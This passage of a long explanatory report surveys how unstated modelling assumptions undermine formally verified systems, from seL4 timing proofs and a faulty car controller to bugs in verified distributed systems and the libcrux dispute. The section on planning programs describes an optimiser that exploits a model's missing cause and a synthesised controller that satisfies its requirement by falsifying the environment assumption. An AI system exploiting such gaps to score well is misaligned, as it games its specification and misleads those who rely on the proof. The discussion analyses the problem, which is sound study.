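- The developers have found all the conditions that keep the kernel's own use of memory normal.
- Other devices either don't write directly to memory or don't misbehave when they do.
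- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

Only the secrecy proof needs the last assumption, and the developers say of it, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers leaks through data that the kernel stores, but not through timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the approach behind the proofs doesn't represent time and so can't support any claim about timing.

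The assumption about devices leaves another cause out of the model. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs remain valid because the developers state that this case is excluded.

Some hardware assumptions are stated in the formal logic, so a dependency tool could report them. The proofs also leave out time, but no formula in them records this. Readers know about the omission because the developers described it in ordinary prose, much as Jaeger and Hardin recommend.

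### How far have proofs about timing come?

The seL4 researchers are now trying to prove *time protection*, which means that one program can't affect another's speed through the hardware they share. The kernel has to divide the larger caches so that each program has its own part, and clear the caches nearest the processor core whenever it switches between programs. Every switch must take the same amount of time, because the time needed to clear a cache can depend on its contents.

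*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) proves that a kernel provides time protection if the hardware meets certain requirements and a model of the kernel that tracks memory use is itself secure. Manufacturers don't disclose the exact order in which a processor accesses memory, so the researchers use the set of all addresses that a program might touch and allow any order. They had to show that this set always stays within the program's own part of memory. The proof covers a single processor core and programs that are not allowed to communicate with each other.

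Preparing the proof also exposed a flaw in an earlier defence. The kernel had loaded its shared data into the cache at every switch to put the cache into a predictable state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads and writes can reliably do this unless one knows the cache's rule for discarding data.

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that work to add time protection to seL4's main proofs is still under way. The x86 and Arm processors the group examined lacked a way to clear some of the relevant hardware. An open RISC-V design now has the missing features.

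Other researchers start from the processor. A *leakage contract* lists everything that may influence what an attacker can observe, such as timing. In Reineke's example, a processor takes 32 cycles to divide one number by another, but only 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract is correct if it lists the divisor but wrong if it lists only the number being divided, because changing the divisor from 0 to 42 would then change the timing without changing anything on the list. If a processor meets its contract and a program never lets a secret affect anything on the list, the secret can't affect the timing.

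*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves that a complete processor design meets such a contract, even though the processor guesses which instructions come next and handles outside interruptions. The paper combines this result with a proof about an encryption program to give a single machine-checked theorem about the two running together. The theorem's observer sees the processor's public outputs in every clock cycle, so the theorem also rules out timing leaks that nobody has thought of. Like u in the tank, this approach limits the total effect without needing a list of causes.

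The theorem does not cover power consumption, timing differences within a cycle, or attackers with physical access. The processor also has a very small instruction set and runs only one thread. Contracts can also be wrong about other chips. Lau and colleagues note that the verified cryptographic library HACL* assumes constant-time multiplication, which some ARM processors don't provide.

Proofs of secrecy also need more care with over-approximation. Leaving the drain's condition free was safe in the tank model because the guarantee applied to each behaviour separately, but secrecy is defined by comparing two behaviours. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a specification that lets a random-number function return any integer. A function that returns a secret integer meets this specification. In Granite, choices that an observer could notice, such as when to handle an interruption, can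 therefore depend only on public information.

Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a mainstream commercial processor. Reineke says the designs are secret, and probably too complex for even the manufacturers to produce one with current methods. Researchers instead test finished chips, and have found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Intel and ARM now offer modes in which the timing of certain instructions doesn't depend on the data, but these modes still allow timing differences caused by the processor's guessing.

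### Obstacles that move out of the way

A model can also include an influence that doesn't exist. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, study an automated car that has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Their model repeats a loop with four parts:

(env; aux; ctrl; plant)*

- *env* puts the obstacle anywhere that leaves the car enough room to brake.
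- *aux*, the ordinary driving software, requests any acceleration within set limits.
- *ctrl*, the safety controller, accepts the request or replaces it with the hardest possible braking.
- *plant* moves the car for up to T seconds.

The guarantee is that the car's position x never passes the obstacle's position c. At speed v, with an ordinary braking rate b, the car needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The assumption in *env* is therefore

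c − x ≥ v²/2b

The assumption looks reasonable, since no controller could avoid an obstacle that appeared directly in front of a moving car. But *env* chooses the obstacle's position again on every pass through the loop, and the assumption applies each time.

The paper's first controller checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle within the next T seconds, even at full acceleration. Let T = 1, b = 3 and the maximum acceleration be 2. The car starts at rest at position 0, with the obstacle at position 1.

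1. The driving software requests an acceleration of 1.8. Even an acceleration of 2 would take the car only as far as 1, so the controller accepts.
2. One second later, the car is at 0.9 and its speed is 1.8. It needs a distance of 1.8²/6 = 0.54 to stop, but has only 0.1.
3. The loop begins again. Since *env* must leave room to brake, the obstacle can't stay at 1 and has to be at 1.44 or beyond.

Selvaraj and colleagues proved a faulty car controller safe because, in the model, driving too fast makes an obstacle move away. A real obstacle would stay where it was, and the car would hit it.

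Their second faulty model leaves the controller nothing to do. It adds an assumption that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance within T seconds. Since *env* always leaves at least that much room, the guarantee holds whatever the safety controller does, and a controller that never brakes would pass. (Taken literally, the assumption doesn't even let a stationary car move off, because its braking distance is zero.)

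For each fault, they prove a condition that excludes it. The condition for the first fault is that, from any state satisfying the proof's loop invariant, *env* must be able to do anything a real obstacle might do, which here means staying still or moving further away. The original invariant, x ≤ c, fails this test because it holds when the car is at 0.9 with a speed of 1.8, but *env* can't keep the obstacle at 1 from that state.

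A stronger invariant requires that the car can always still stop:

v² ≤ 2b(c − x)

This one passes the test, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof fails as it should. Selvaraj and colleagues then corrected the controller so that it also checks whether the car could stop after accelerating. If A is the highest acceleration, the new check is

c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b

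In the example, the right-hand side is 1 + 4/6, or about 1.67. The obstacle is only 1 away, so the new controller overrides the request.

The condition for the second fault is that the invariant must fail in at least one case when *ctrl* is deleted from the loop. If the invariant still holds in every case, the proof has not tested the controller. This is the removal test that dependency tools use, applied to a whole component. The corrected model meets both conditions.

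Monitoring the model's assumptions while the car is driving would not be enough to fix the first fault. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that the monitor would detect the problem only after the controller had made its unsafe choice.

### When does a simpler causal model give the right answers?

Every model leaves out some causes, so engineers need to know when this is harmless. The theory of *causal abstraction* gives conditions under which a simple causal model agrees with a more detailed one about the effects of *interventions*. An intervention sets a quantity to some value regardless of what would normally determine it.

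Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, compare two ways to predict an intervention's effect:

1. Carry out the intervention in the detailed model, then summarise the result in the simpler model's terms.
2. Translate the intervention into the simpler model's terms, then work out its effect there.

The simpler model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if both routes give the same answer for every intervention under consideration. In symbols, let D(a) be the result of intervention a in the detailed model and C(b) the result of intervention b in the simpler one. Let h be the abstraction map between states and w the translation of interventions. The condition is

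h(D(a)) = C(w(a)) for every a

When the results are random, the two routes must give the same probabilities. The translation must also preserve how interventions combine, so that adding an intervention in the detailed model never contradicts an earlier one in the simpler model.

Researchers once treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease, but experiments that used diets to change it gave conflicting results. The total combines two types, LDL, which increases the risk, and HDL, which reduces it. Suppose for simplicity that each unit of LDL adds 1 to a risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. One diet raises LDL by 10, and another raises HDL by 10. Both raise total cholesterol by 10, but the first adds 10 to the risk score and the second subtracts 10. A model that contains only the total predicts the same change in risk for both diets, so it must be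 wrong about at least one.

In the recirculating tank, let W be the total amount of water in the tank and the pipe. Until water spills, W′ = W + i, whatever the drain does. A model that tracks only W therefore correctly predicts how any change to the supply or the drain affects the total. A model that tracks only the level can get the level wrong because it leaves out the water in the pipe. If the level is 7, the pipe holds 2 units and the supply adds 1, it predicts a level of 8, but the true level will be 10. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) uses the term *abstraction error* for this kind of mismatch, which here is 2 units.

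Whether a simplification works depends on which interventions people might make. Suppose someone bails out the tank until the level is 3. W could then be 3 or 5, depending on what is in the pipe, so "set the level to 3" doesn't correspond to a single value of W. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes this kind of case as a partial intervention on a variable in the simpler model.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model can safely leave out a variable that influences nothing else in it. If the model has no causal loops, it can also leave out a variable that nobody intervenes on, because that variable's influence becomes part of the random variation in the remaining variables. For example, if the tank's drain jams at random one day in a hundred, a model with no variable for jams can still give the right probabilities for the level. But it may give the wrong ones once somebody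 can jam or clear the drain on purpose.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that exact transformations are too easy to find if one considers only a few interventions. One of their examples involves a missing arrow. Two models each contain binary variables X and Y. In the first model, X causes Y to take the same value, and in the second the variables are unconnected. If one considers only interventions that set X in the first model and interventions that set X and Y to the same value in the second, then Y equals X in every case, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

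The proposed solution is to let the map between states determine how interventions translate. In this example, the map leaves X and Y unchanged, so "set X to 0" in one model must translate into "set X to 0" in the other. The models then disagree about Y. An even stricter version requires the simpler model to correctly predict the result of every intervention that can be described using its variables.

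### Why might a search find the missing cause?

Engineers could test the recirculating tank a thousand times, each time starting with a level of 3 and an empty pipe and adding at most 4 units. The level would never exceed 7, so the drain would never open and the return pipe would stay empty. The old model, which ignores the pipe, would predict every reading correctly.

The engineers then use this model in a planning program that controls the supply to send as much water as possible through the drain. According to the model, the best plan is to keep the supply at 1 unit per step. The level should rise to 8 and then alternate between 7 and 8, which is safe according to the original proof. But in the real tank, the level rises from 3 to 8 in five steps and the tank overflows five steps later. The program's objective favours opening the drain as often as possible, and the missing channel matters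 only when the drain opens, so the plan runs into the model's error even though the program was not searching for one.

During the five steps that take the level from 8 to overflowing, the drain opens four times, one more than the model predicts. A program that learned from experience would at first find its plan working better than expected, because the tank was draining some of the same water twice.

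A planning program compares many possible actions and picks the one with the highest predicted score. An action can score highly because it is good, or because the model leaves out a cause that would spoil it. The more actions the program considers, the more chances it has to find one whose score is wrongly high. Errors that make good actions look bad do less harm, since the program ignores those actions. A model that is accurate about most actions may therefore be badly wrong about the one the program chooses.

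Selvaraj and colleagues note a similar problem in software that designs controllers automatically. The software looks for a controller that meets a requirement as long as the environment behaves as assumed. A controller can satisfy this condition by making the assumption false, as the car did by driving so fast that the obstacle had to move.

A search doesn't always lead to the missing cause. If the cause is unrelated to the program's goal, the program may be no more likely to encounter it than a human operator. Engineers can also restrict the program to actions whose effects they have checked. For the tank, this could mean never letting the level reach 8, but then the program couldn't send any water through the drain.

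## How often do unstated assumptions break verified systems?

The Wi-Fi attack and the binary search bug became famous because they were surprising, so they give little idea of how often verified systems fail in this way. A few researchers have looked for evidence by searching for bugs in systems that others had verified.

In every verified system, proofs cover some parts, and the developers trust the rest without proof. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, calls the line between the two the *verification boundary*. Most of the bugs that researchers found were on the unproved side, often very close to the boundary.

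### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data. The hard part of such a system is its protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent when servers crash or messages arrive late. All three had machine-checked proofs that the code implements its protocol correctly.

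The researchers read the code and documentation, guessed what might be missing, and tested their guesses. They also wrote a *fuzzer*, a program that tests software with unusual inputs to make it fail. Theirs interfered with the network and the disk, for example by duplicating packets or interrupting writes. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

They found 16 bugs:

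- 2 in the specifications
- 3 in the verification tools
- 11 in the *shim layer*, a few hundred lines of mostly unproved code that connect the proved program to the operating system

They spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, but found none.

Two of the shim-layer bugs came from facts about networks that the models left out. Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a basic way of sending packets that can lose, reorder or duplicate them. Chapar promises that a client who sees an effect can also see its cause, but a duplicated packet can break that promise:

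1. Client A stores "NA" under the name `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under `key-effect`.
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to another server, which applies it again. On that server, `key` goes back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" from that server, but finds "NA" where the request should be.

Before applying an update, a server checks that it already has every earlier update the new one depends on. An old update passes this check too. The check is enough if each update arrives exactly once, which the algorithm assumes but UDP doesn't ensure. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the communication properties in the formal model hold, so a reader of the model could have found the assumption.

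The other bug was in Verdi, which receives clients' requests over TCP. TCP delivers bytes reliably and in order, but it doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins, so a server reading from the connection may get only part of a request. Verdi's shim layer was written as if every read returned a whole request, and the server crashed when it tried to decode a partial one. The proved part of Verdi deals only with whole requests, so the proof doesn't cover this case. The fix is to store the incoming bytes until the request is complete.

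One failure occurred in code that Verdi's developers generated from their proved program. When a server restarts after a crash, another server lists the updates the restarted server missed. The function that builds this list calls itself once per update, so if there are more than 500,000 updates, it runs out of stack memory and crashes the second server too. The proof did not model memory limits, just as the proof of binary search did not model a limit on the size of integers.

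Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. The Verdi and Chapar proofs didn't establish that the servers would keep responding, so such failures didn't contradict them.

The bugs in the specifications and tools didn't harm the running servers, but they made verification less meaningful. IronFleet's servers ignore repeated requests, as they should, but the specification never required this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider the feature part of the property they were proving. In a sample program for Chapar's clients, an assertion repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail.

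The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which reported success if the prover crashed. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash because it came with incompatible libraries, so any program would pass verification, even one that asserted a falsehood.

Fonseca and colleagues used their findings to build a test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It tests only what surrounds the proved code, for instance by running the shim layer by itself on a faulty network. But they designed the kit around these bugs, so it might catch a smaller share of the bugs in another system.

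### The dispute over libcrux

A more recent case involves libcrux, a library of cryptographic programs written in Rust, and hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages. The company Cryspen develops both, and the messaging app Signal depends on code from each. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance".

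Nadim Kobeissi, of the auditing firm Symbolic Software, began publishing bugs in these libraries on 5 February 2026. *Verification Theatre* describes thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in code that nobody had proved correct. One, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs silently returned to zero after reaching its largest value. The library would then reuse counter values under the same key, the kind of reuse that made the attack on WPA2 possible.

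A third bug was in the code that checks digital signatures. In one version of the signature scheme, the code should reject any signature containing a number of 130,994 or more. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that a programmer doubled one constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. The format can't represent numbers larger than 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature. Cryspen fixed this in March.

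Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan answered the first findings on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan argues that bugs in verified projects nearly always turn up in the small unproved parts, which people have to test and review like any other code. The main evidence is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code and add about 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C, which makes up little more than 1% of the total. In libcrux, Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs in unproved code, one of them Bhargavan's own, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

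Kobeissi replied the same day with three findings. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is Cryspen) describes two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and one false lemma. ML-KEM is a method for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers.

The simplest is a rounding error. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2 before dividing and then drop any fraction. ML-KEM compresses numbers by a calculation that divides by 3,329, so the specification correctly adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits kept, so it should add half of that. The specification adds 1,664 here too. With d = 4, it decompresses 0 to

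(0 × 3,329 + 1,664) / 16 = 104

when the answer should be 0. The other specification error leaves out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial. The false lemma states that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. A few days later Kobeissi added a fourth error, a definition of multiplication that returned x × x instead of x × y.

The program that users run was correct in all four cases, so Bhargavan's sentence is true only if "verified code" means the running program and excludes the specifications and proofs.

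But the specification errors also show that the checking had gone wrong. The program decompresses 0 to 0, while the specification gives 104, so no valid proof could show that they agree. Kobeissi found that the build settings made the verifier accept some modules without checking them, including the one that should have linked this program to its specification. The project's documentation listed that module as verified. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again, but Kobeissi found no automated run that enabled the full check for the slowest modules. Both statements can be true, because a run that skips those modules still counts as running the verifier.

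Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's work with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. Both projects had the same types of failure, but their developers differed in how well they documented what the proofs covered and whether they ran the proofs automatically as the code changed. No proof covers everything, but developers can choose how clearly to document its limits.

### Proofs about a slightly different program

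Cryspen's developers use a tool called hax to translate Rust code into F*, a language designed for proofs, and then prove things about the translation rather than the Rust itself. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) looks for places where the translation differs from the original and gives five small programs that exploit them.

One of these differences is a modelling choice about sums that are too large for their 32 bits. In the Rust builds that programmers use for testing, such a sum stops the program with an error, but in the builds that users receive, the number normally wraps around and the program continues. The translation assumes that the program stops. A proof may therefore show that a calculation either gives the right answer or stops, while the version on a user's phone can carry on with a wrong number.

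Another problem is that the proof library for hax described bit rotation, which many ciphers use, only by the type of its result. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) points out that F* therefore can't distinguish a rotation by 16 places from one by 15, so a badly weakened cipher would pass verification, though ordinary tests would catch the error. Two of the programs use loops that F* could prove nothing useful about. In the last program, the developer wrote a false assumption that has no effect when the program runs but lets F* prove anything.

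Three of the five programs passed full verification. Kobeissi wrote the programs as demonstrations, so they don't show that anyone has released software with these faults. Kobeissi also confirmed that hax gives real proofs for simple arithmetic and for loops with a fixed number of repetitions, which make up much of cryptography.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes a similar mismatch in Lean. In an extreme case, a text function's logical definition returned an empty string, while its compiled version returned the whole text. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A dependency tool did help here, because `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom that the compiler is correct.

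In all these examples, the proved algorithm itself was sound. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) reports a case where it wasn't. The case involves a *zero-knowledge* protocol, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. Its developers, including Pereira, had verified it in the proof assistant EasyCrypt and generated a program from the result.

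Oechsner and colleagues found that both of the protocol's main guarantees failed in a program described as high-assurance. The machine-checked proof was meant to show that nobody can convince an honest verifier of a false statement, but it had been set up incorrectly, and an attacker could do this. The formal definition of "revealing nothing", which the developers had inherited from earlier work, was inadequate for protocols of this type, and the verifier could recover the secret.

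### What caused the bugs?

The table sorts the bugs from the two studies that give counts. This sorting is partly subjective, because an unproved shim layer can fail through ordinary carelessness or because nobody considered how networks behave.

| Cause | Distributed systems | libcrux and hpke-rs |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the network, disk or memory left out of the model | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong or incomplete specification | 2 | 3 |
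| False lemma | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty verification tool | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary mistake in unproved code | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 13 |

The eight bugs in the top row involve duplicated packets, lost packets, half-read requests, half-written log entries, the stack overflow and, in three cases, packet size. Verdi also deletes its old backup before the new one is safely on disk. This could count as a ninth if it comes from a false assumption about disks, but it may just be a mistake in the order of two steps.

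The zero-knowledge protocol adds one incorrect proof and one incorrect definition. The definition could count as either a specification error or a modelling choice. The difference between Rust's debug and release builds is clearly a modelling choice, but the table leaves it out because Kobeissi's programs were demonstrations.

On this count, modelling choices caused 8 of the 29 bugs, and ordinary mistakes in unproved code caused 12. Those 12 should worry anyone who takes "formally verified" to describe a whole product, but they need no new theory, since developers can find them with tests and reviews or by extending the proofs. The prover itself was rarely at fault. Even the three tool bugs in the table were in the software around the prover, not in the part that does the reasoning. The newsletter Computer Things likewise lists a prover accepting a wrong proof as much rarer than every other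 way for verified code to go wrong.

### Did the proved parts have fewer bugs?

There is decent evidence that verification prevented protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Of 555 serious bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems after eight months of searching.

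They explain this by redundancy. A mistake in ordinary code is enough to cause a failure, but a mistake in proved code survives only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it, which is much less likely. The explanation fits libcrux, where the decompression code was right but its specification was wrong. It also suggests how the zero-knowledge protocol could fail, since the proof and the program came from the same flawed model.

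Compilers can be compared more fairly, because the same test can be run on all of them. Fonseca and colleagues recount an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, which has a correctness proof. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the bugs in CompCert were in its unproved front end, and its verified optimisation passes had none.

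That article reports a similar test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Over about 19 hours, an AI agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests on it. The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip itself, but they found one in the C++ code that runs all Lean programs, and a crash in an unproved part of lean-zip that reads archive files. The lack of memory errors in lean-zip is weaker evidence for proofs than it seems, because Lean's design already rules out most such errors, whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program. The theorem proved for lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, which doesn't cover memory errors.

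Bug counts also exclude the mistakes that verification prevents. Anthropic reports that Claude, while proving properties of the 123 libraries, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Once someone fixes such a bug during the proof, later studies of the verified program will not count it.

### Why the counts don't give a rate

These findings don't show how often unstated assumptions break verified systems. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many assumptions the systems rest on, or at least how many systems exist and how long people have used them, and nobody has collected that data. The studies that give counts cover three research prototypes and the libraries of one company, whose main library was still in pre-release. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare their totals for verified and unverified systems. The unverified systems were larger, had far more users and came with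 bug reports, whereas the researchers had to find the bugs in the verified ones themselves.

The totals also depend on how long people look. Kobeissi's count for Cryspen's software rose from ten on 17 February 2026 to eleven two days later. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) then examined the company's programs for secure web connections, and by April the count was sixteen, although the software hadn't become worse in those weeks. Donaldson (2026) argues more generally in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that whether a search finds bugs depends as much on how reliable the software is, and how thoroughly others have already tested it, as on how clever the search is.

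For modelling choices, the findings depend even more on where people look. Fonseca and colleagues used a fuzzer that disturbed the network and the disk, and most of the missing facts they found concern networks and disks. They left hardware and operating systems out of the study. Kobeissi mostly compared code and specifications with published standards, which is a good way to find a wrong constant but can't find a fact that the standard also leaves out. Such an audit would have passed a Wi-Fi device that reinstalled its key, because the standard specified that behaviour. The zero in the table's top row may therefore be due more to the method than to the software.

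*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal's own code, including its post-quantum handshake. The proofs are about the machine code that runs on the processor, so they don't depend on a translator such as hax or a Rust compiler, and a difference between two kinds of build can't invalidate them. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and Lean checked all of them. But the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. If those lines contain a wrong constant or leave out something the processor does, the proofs won't reveal it.

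## How can unstated assumptions be found before and during operation?

Tests of the code around a proof catch a missing fact only if they happen to involve it, as the tests with duplicated network packets did. Before the system goes into use, engineers can also examine the model itself by asking what its terms refer to and what its structure rules out. Once the system is running, they can compare its behaviour with what the model allows, which sometimes exposes an assumption nobody had considered.

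### What does each term refer to?

A cheap place to start is with Jackson's *designations*, the written rules for recognising what each basic term refers to. Jackson gives this example:

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y

Without the word "genetic", readers couldn't tell whether stepmothers count, and "natural mother" would leave it unclear whether surrogate mothers do. No rule settles every case, so Jackson asks only that a rule be good enough for the cases that will arise while the system is in use. For example, "b is a bird" is precise enough for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

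For the tank's level, an engineer might write:

Level(t, x) ≅ at the end of step t, the water at the wall gauge stands at the mark for x units

Writing this down raises questions that are easy to miss when the water level is just called x. The water may be between two marks on the gauge, and if it is sloshing, a gauge on one wall may show less than the level at the opposite wall.

The drain is harder, because the model has no term for it. It appears only as the number 2 in the transition relation. An engineer who gives the drain a term of its own could designate it in at least two ways:

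- Open(t) ≅ during step t, the controller sends the drain valve the signal to open
- Open(t) ≅ during step t, 2 units of water leave through the drain pipe

These agree unless the drain jams. The same confusion contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was on in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the lack of a clear designation for "valve shut" made this mistake easy.

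Jackson also separates designations from definitions. A warehouse can define its expected stock as all recorded deliveries minus everything issued. The number of items actually on the shelves needs a designation, because someone has to count them. To say that the two numbers are always equal is then to claim something about the world, namely that no items are stolen or added without a record.

The tank has the same two quantities. Its expected level is the starting level plus the inflow minus the drained water, and its actual level is what the gauge shows. Claiming that they always agree means claiming that u, the unexplained inflow, is always 0. The original model used x for both levels, so it could not express this claim.

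Jackson notes another problem with leaving designations out. A reader who sees a statement that looks false will usually assume that its terms mean something else, and so won't challenge it. But designations help only with terms that somebody has introduced, so nobody would write one for a return pipe that isn't in the model.

### A list beside the model

Some assumptions don't belong to any particular term. In *Capturing Assumptions while Designing a Verification Model for Embedded Systems*, Marincic, Mader and Wieringa recommend keeping a plain-language list of assumptions with the verified model. The list covers the control software, the system it runs on and the surroundings. They argue that the model and the list together make a better case that the system is correct than either does alone.

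In a related paper, *Modelling Embedded Systems by Non-Monotonic Refinement*, Mader, Marincic and Wupper describe a way to produce such a list. They start with a requirement that is too strong to be met and weaken it as they learn about the machine. For a washing machine, the first requirement is clean clothes at any time, immediately. They then write down what each part needs and what it delivers. The tumbler removes 99% of the dirt in an hour, given 30 litres of water at 60 °C and no more than 4.5 kg of clothes. Each limit weakens the requirement, and an engineer can later trace the limit to the part it came from. At this stage they also notice that the clothes come out wet and that they had left dryness out of the first requirement.

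For the tank, the analysis would start with the claim "the tank never overflows, whatever happens". The drain removes 2 units per step if its valve moves, its pipe is clear and the water has somewhere to go. That last condition could have led someone to ask where the water goes, and so to find the return pipe.

The process needs a stopping point. Mader and colleagues stop when everyone involved is willing to take the remaining assumptions for granted, and they leave the level of detail to experts on the machine. For example, a model can treat a valve as either open or shut, or it can describe a flow that changes gradually, depending on whether small amounts of liquid matter. Only some of the assumptions go into the model.

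The Twente group took its method to Neopost, a company whose machines fold letters and put them into envelopes. Neopost's engineers tested their control software on an emulator, a computer that imitates the machinery. As Marincic, Mader and Wieringa (2009) explain in *A handbook supporting model-driven software development*, the emulator covered only some of the machine's possible behaviours, and its builders relied on assumptions about what the software would never do. The handbook includes a part on such assumptions and was partly meant to make modelling depend less on who does it. The researchers validated it through interviews with staff, which can show whether engineers find the handbook useful but not how many assumptions it would help them find.

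A list of assumptions in ordinary language can also stop matching the model, since no tool compares the two. In *RoboWorld*, Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues address this for robots by having engineers write assumptions about the robot's surroundings in a limited form of English whose sentences have an exact mathematical meaning. People can then read the same sentences that the verification uses.

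### Questions based on the model's structure

Engineers may still leave an assumption off the list because it seems too obvious to mention. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems and Models* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for assumptions in the model's structure instead of relying on people's memories. It describes five structural features that tend to hide assumptions and suggests questions to ask about each. The table applies this classification to the tank.

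| Feature | What it takes for granted | A question about the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction: one name stands for something complicated | The details left out don't matter | What does the drain need in order to remove 2 units? |
| Disjoint sets and separate parts | Nothing belongs to two sets, and every combination of parts is safe or impossible | Can the drain be open and blocked at once? |
| Atomic transitions | Nothing important happens partway through a step | How high can the water rise during a step? |
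| Containment: a rule for a whole state covers everything inside it | No part needs special treatment | Can an emergency stop interrupt a drain that is half open? |
| Completeness | The model lists every state and every cause | What else can raise the level? |

Several of the failures described earlier fit these categories. An atomic transition hid the pressure surge between two readings. The attack on the key-storage device worked because the model put encrypted keys and encrypted messages in separate sets, although the device couldn't tell them apart. Harel and colleagues give another example, a traffic model that separates road users from stationary obstacles. A house would normally be classed as an obstacle, but that classification is wrong when a truck is carrying the house along the road.

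One suggested way to check assumptions about atomic transitions is to find every step that changes more than one variable and ask what happens if only some of the changes have taken place. This check would have exposed the fault in the two control units that swapped roles by copying each other's mode.

Every constant in a model carries two assumptions, that its value is right and that the same value applies in every case. The second is easier to miss. For example, the tank model assumes that the drain removes 2 units per step at levels of both 8 and 10, although deeper water would probably drain faster.

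Completeness is the most difficult category. Reviewers tend to check what a diagram shows, and almost nothing in it points to what is missing. The number of questions is also a problem. Asking about every pair of items in a 1,000-item model would take 499,500 questions, so Harel and colleagues expect tools to sample the pairs or pick suspicious ones.

Another of their suggestions needs no model. Engineers can reread old trouble reports that were closed because everything had "worked as expected". The person who filed such a report expected something else, and the difference may be an assumption that users didn't know about.

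### Can language models do the asking?

Harel and colleagues ran a few small experiments with ChatGPT, using GPT-4, to see whether software could take over some of this work. In one, they gave it a model that recorded only whether a vehicle was moving and whether its engine was on, plus a couple of examples of finer distinctions. ChatGPT suggested ten more things to track, including load, tyre condition and driver fatigue.

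Another experiment is more informative because ChatGPT missed two assumptions. The researchers asked it for the equations of a pendulum's motion and then for the assumptions behind them. It listed thirteen, such as a rigid rod and no friction, but left out that the pivot stays fixed in space and that the pendulum swings in a single plane. When the researchers asked about both directly in a separate experiment, it answered correctly.

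So GPT-4 could state both assumptions, but didn't when given a general request. Harel and colleagues conclude that a tool should always ask which points are fixed in space and how many dimensions the problem has. The same questions would apply to any mechanical model.

These experiments show little more than that the idea is workable, and the researchers call them rudimentary. A pendulum is a standard textbook example, so a language model's training data probably includes many discussions of the assumptions behind it, which is unlikely for a new control system. The experiments also don't give an error rate, and GPT-4 is now so far behind current models that its two omissions are weak evidence of what a model would miss today.

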